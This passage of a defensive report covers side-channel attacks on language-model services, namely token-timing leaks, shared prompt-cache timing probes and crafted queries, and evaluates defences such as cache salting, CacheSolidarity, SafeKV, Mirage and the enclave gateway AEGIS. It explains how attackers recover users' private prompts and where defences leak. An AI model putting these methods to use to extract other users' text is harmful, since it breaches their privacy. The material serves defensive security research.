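|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, Microsoft | 83.6% | 75.9% | 86.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 82.2% | 81.7% | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 79.6% | 75.9% | 98.2% | 93.8% |
| Grok 3 mini, xAI | 70.4% | 66.7% | 90.0% | 72.1% |
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 64.4% | 64.6% | 95.3% | 88.6% |

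The fake packets reduced the timing leak by at most about eight percentage points, and on two of these models they made almost no difference. Pouryousef and colleagues similarly conclude from their own measurements that a defence has to reshape the traffic as a whole, because sizes, times, bursts and the progress of a reply all carry related information.

Microsoft also advises worried users to choose services that don't stream their replies. This hides the gaps between tokens and leaves only the total time. However, the company that builds an app normally decides whether to request streamed replies, so the advice does little against a company that wants the timings.

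### Separating prompt caches

Cache defences protect a provider's customers from each other. They don't affect attacks that use crafted queries, because those exploit differences in how the model answers and don't need a shared cache.

Providers commonly keep a separate cache for each organisation, account or project, and Anthropic has narrowed its boundary from the organisation to the workspace, according to *CacheSolidarity*. But these boundaries may not separate an intermediary service from its own users. If an app sends everyone's requests through its own account, its users may share a cache, as some of OpenRouter's customers did in Fahey's tests. Fahey found no sharing when customers used their own keys, although OpenRouter could still read their text.

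The standard way to separate caches is to use a salt, a value that differs between customers. Serving programs cut each prompt into blocks (16 tokens long in the widely used vLLM) and label each block with a key calculated from its tokens and the previous block's key. Mixing a salt into the first key therefore changes all the later ones, so two customers who send identical prompts get different keys. vLLM added an optional salt after someone registered its shared cache as a security vulnerability, but it still shares the cache by default.

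In *Governing the KV Cache*, the calculation added only 1.3 microseconds per request. The main slowdown comes from preventing customers from reusing each other's cached work. In Yan and Zhang's tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, fully separating customers' caches made the median wait for the first token 44 to 46 percent longer.

*Governing the KV Cache* proposes a version that keeps more of the time saved by sharing. If many customers' prompts start with the same instructions, the provider could leave that part shared and apply the salt only where the prompts diverge. With 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones, this would keep an estimated 93 percent of the time saved by full sharing, or 63 percent if only 1,500 tokens were shared. These figures are extrapolations from timings on one graphics processor, and current serving programs have no setting for applying the salt this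 way. The shared part would stay exposed, so a stranger could still check whether anyone was using a particular confidential template.

The paper tested its defence only in a simulation, where salting reduced the attacks' success rate from 100 percent to zero. Both numbers follow from how the simulation works, as the paper acknowledges. Its results for weaker defences are more informative. Clearing the cache between sessions left one attack with a success rate of 19.5 percent and another with 9.8 percent. Random delays almost completely stopped an attack that compares timing patterns, but had no effect on one that the simulation allowed to detect cache hits directly.

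### Sharing caches selectively

Several systems from 2026 try to keep most of the sharing between customers. CacheSolidarity lets customers reuse each other's stored text, but flags a passage as suspicious when a second customer reuses it. From then on, other customers can reuse the text up to that point but not what its owner wrote next. This should stop an attacker from trying one ending after another.

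*CacheSolidarity* also reports when the leak is worth defending against. Cache hits were easier to tell from misses when the matching text was long, the model was large and the server was lightly loaded. The timing difference was smaller on a newer, faster graphics processor, and at high load, waiting times hid it almost entirely. The system can therefore switch its protection off when it estimates, from the current load, prompt lengths and measurements taken in advance, that hits and misses take about equally long.

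In tests on vLLM, CacheSolidarity achieved up to 70 percent more cache reuse and 30 percent lower latency than complete separation, and stayed within 5 to 10 percent of unrestricted sharing. Checking a request took 0.007 milliseconds. On four collections of real prompts, it protected about 96 percent of those that contained private information. It did not protect secrets in the first block of a prompt, or secrets that an attacker guessed on the first attempt, before the system had flagged anything. The paper still recommends complete separation for applications that need absolute security.

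SafeKV, an earlier system, checks each prompt for private information and separates only those where it finds some. According to *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026), SafeKV's developers reported that it stopped more than 94 percent of attacks and reduced the extra wait for the first token from about 50 percent to 12 percent. In the *CacheSolidarity* tests, a reconstruction of SafeKV missed about 3 percent of prompts with secrets, including indirect ones such as a remark about picking up insulin every week.

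Attackers try many continuations of the same text, so Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, counts new continuations. By default, it allows one at normal speed, then delays replies so that a cache hit takes as long as a slow miss. The model still reuses the stored work, which frees the processor for other requests. An attack that had recovered 92.4 percent of its targets on a 14-billion-parameter model recovered at most 0.2 percent with Mirage running. The wait for ordinary requests grew by no more than 1.5 percent.

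Hiding a cache hit may be harder than this result suggests. Sun and Xiao (2026) point out in *Where the Savings Go* that a hit lets the server start the next request sooner, so every request waiting behind it gets an earlier reply. An attacker can detect this from its own other requests, even if the reply to its guess arrives at the usual time. Defences that delay only the reply with the hit therefore don't remove this signal, and Mirage appears to have this weakness because it passes the freed time to other requests.

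Sun and Xiao could almost always tell whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache when the server was running at up to half its capacity. Random delays hid most of the timing difference only when they were at least roughly ten times as long as the time the cache saved. CacheSolidarity's flags also leaked information. The measurements mostly come from single servers, and attacks needed longer texts to get a reading when several servers shared the work.

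Sun and Xiao also prove a limit that applies to any such system. If customers notice a benefit from text that strangers stored, they can learn something about those strangers from it. Reducing this leakage also reduces the benefit to customers, and with no leakage, only the provider can keep the savings. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of people who trust one another. The company running a gateway or app would then have to tell the provider which user each request belongs to.

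### Gateways that can't read the text

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes AEGIS, a gateway whose operator can't read the requests passing through it. A normal gateway decrypts each request, chooses a provider account and encrypts the request again. AEGIS decrypts requests inside an enclave, which is sealed hardware similar to what Meta uses for WhatsApp. The operator's ordinary software still handles passwords, billing and the choice of account.

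A small program on the user's computer checks the enclave before sending it any text. The enclave supplies a signed fingerprint of the software inside it, and the program compares this with the fingerprint of published code that the user, or someone the user trusts, has inspected. If the two differ, the program sends nothing. The code that handles the text is only 851 lines long, so inspecting it is realistic. When the researchers planted one flaw in each of ten copies of the code, the coding agent Claude Code found all ten flaws and Codex found eight.

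The gateway adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, of which 3.7 come from simply relaying it. A four-megabyte request takes 183 milliseconds longer. In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked operators from changing replies and from searching requests for passwords.

AEGIS doesn't hide timing. The operator can still see when messages pass and how large they are, and the gateway adds no padding or random delays. The median gap between chunks of the reply is 3.5 milliseconds, compared with 3.0 for a direct connection, which is good for users but leaves the timing signal intact. Any padding the provider adds is lost, because the enclave repackages the reply before sending it on. The operator also receives the number of tokens in each exchange for billing, so it doesn't need to estimate the length from the time.

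AEGIS passes on each request exactly as it left the user's software, so the gateway's operator can't add the crafted query that Carlini and Nasr's attacker needs. The operator can then attack only passively. This protection fails if an app's developer puts the crafted query into the request before it reaches the gateway, because AEGIS would deliver it unchanged.

The researchers suggest, as future work, putting timing defences inside the enclave, where users could verify them and the operator couldn't switch them off. Doing so would make the enclave's code longer and harder to inspect.

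### Controls on the service itself

The remaining options restrict the company that writes the template. Parameterised queries, the usual remedy for SQL injection, are not a useful guide here because they restrict visitors but not the programmer. Nobody appears to have tested any of the following controls against crafted queries.

A provider or app store could require each service to submit its template for approval and then use it unchanged. This would remove much of the attacker's freedom, since Carlini and Nasr's attacks combine the same message with many different instructions or questions. With a fixed template, the service could ask only one question about each message, though that might still be enough to learn whether the message concerned medicine.

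Reviewers would also struggle to recognise a bad template, because a crafted query can look like an ordinary instruction. Automated reviewers missed the instruction packages that Li and colleagues had altered. A provider could instead time a template on sample messages to see whether the delays depended on the content, but it would have to repeat the test whenever it changed how it ran the model. Fixed templates would also burden honest companies, which often adjust their instructions or fill them with different documents for each request.

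Limiting the number of requests about the same message would help most with long secrets. Carlini and Nasr's best question for the smaller pair of models could reveal at most 0.82 bits per answer, so an attacker limited to three answers would learn at most about 2.5 of the 10 bits in a number from 1 to 1,000. The limit would do little to protect a secret that a single question can reveal.

Such a limit is hard to define. Chatbots normally resend the earlier part of a conversation with each new message, and AI agents do the same as they work through a task, so the provider may receive the same private text dozens of times in an hour. The provider would have to count the different questions asked about a message, not how often the message appeared. Even that count could catch some honest services, which check, translate and summarise the same text in separate requests. Meta avoids part of this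 problem in WhatsApp by requiring the user to do something before the phone sends messages to Meta's AI system.

Mirage is the closest tested defence to such a limit. It counts different continuations of the same text and slows down replies once there are too many. The current version wouldn't stop crafted queries. It counts continuations only when the text before them is the same, so it could miss repeated questions if the private input came after the wording that changed. It also delays every token in a reply by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens don't change. The gap that revealed the digit, between the first token and the second, would still be visible.

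A provider can monitor for attacks without placing new restrictions on honest services. *Governing the KV Cache* considers how a provider with limited staff might choose which customers to inspect for suspicious use of a shared cache. In a calculation with ten customers whose value to an attacker varied widely, focusing inspections on the valuable ones reduced the attacker's expected gain by 12.6 percent compared with inspecting at random. The paper reports much larger benefits from a simulation, but the simulated attacker did not try to avoid inspection.

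To detect crafted queries, a provider would need to recognise a private message it had seen before. It would have to keep the message, or at least a fingerprint of it, for as long as an attacker might spread out the queries. Customers with a Zero Data Retention setting have asked it not to do this.
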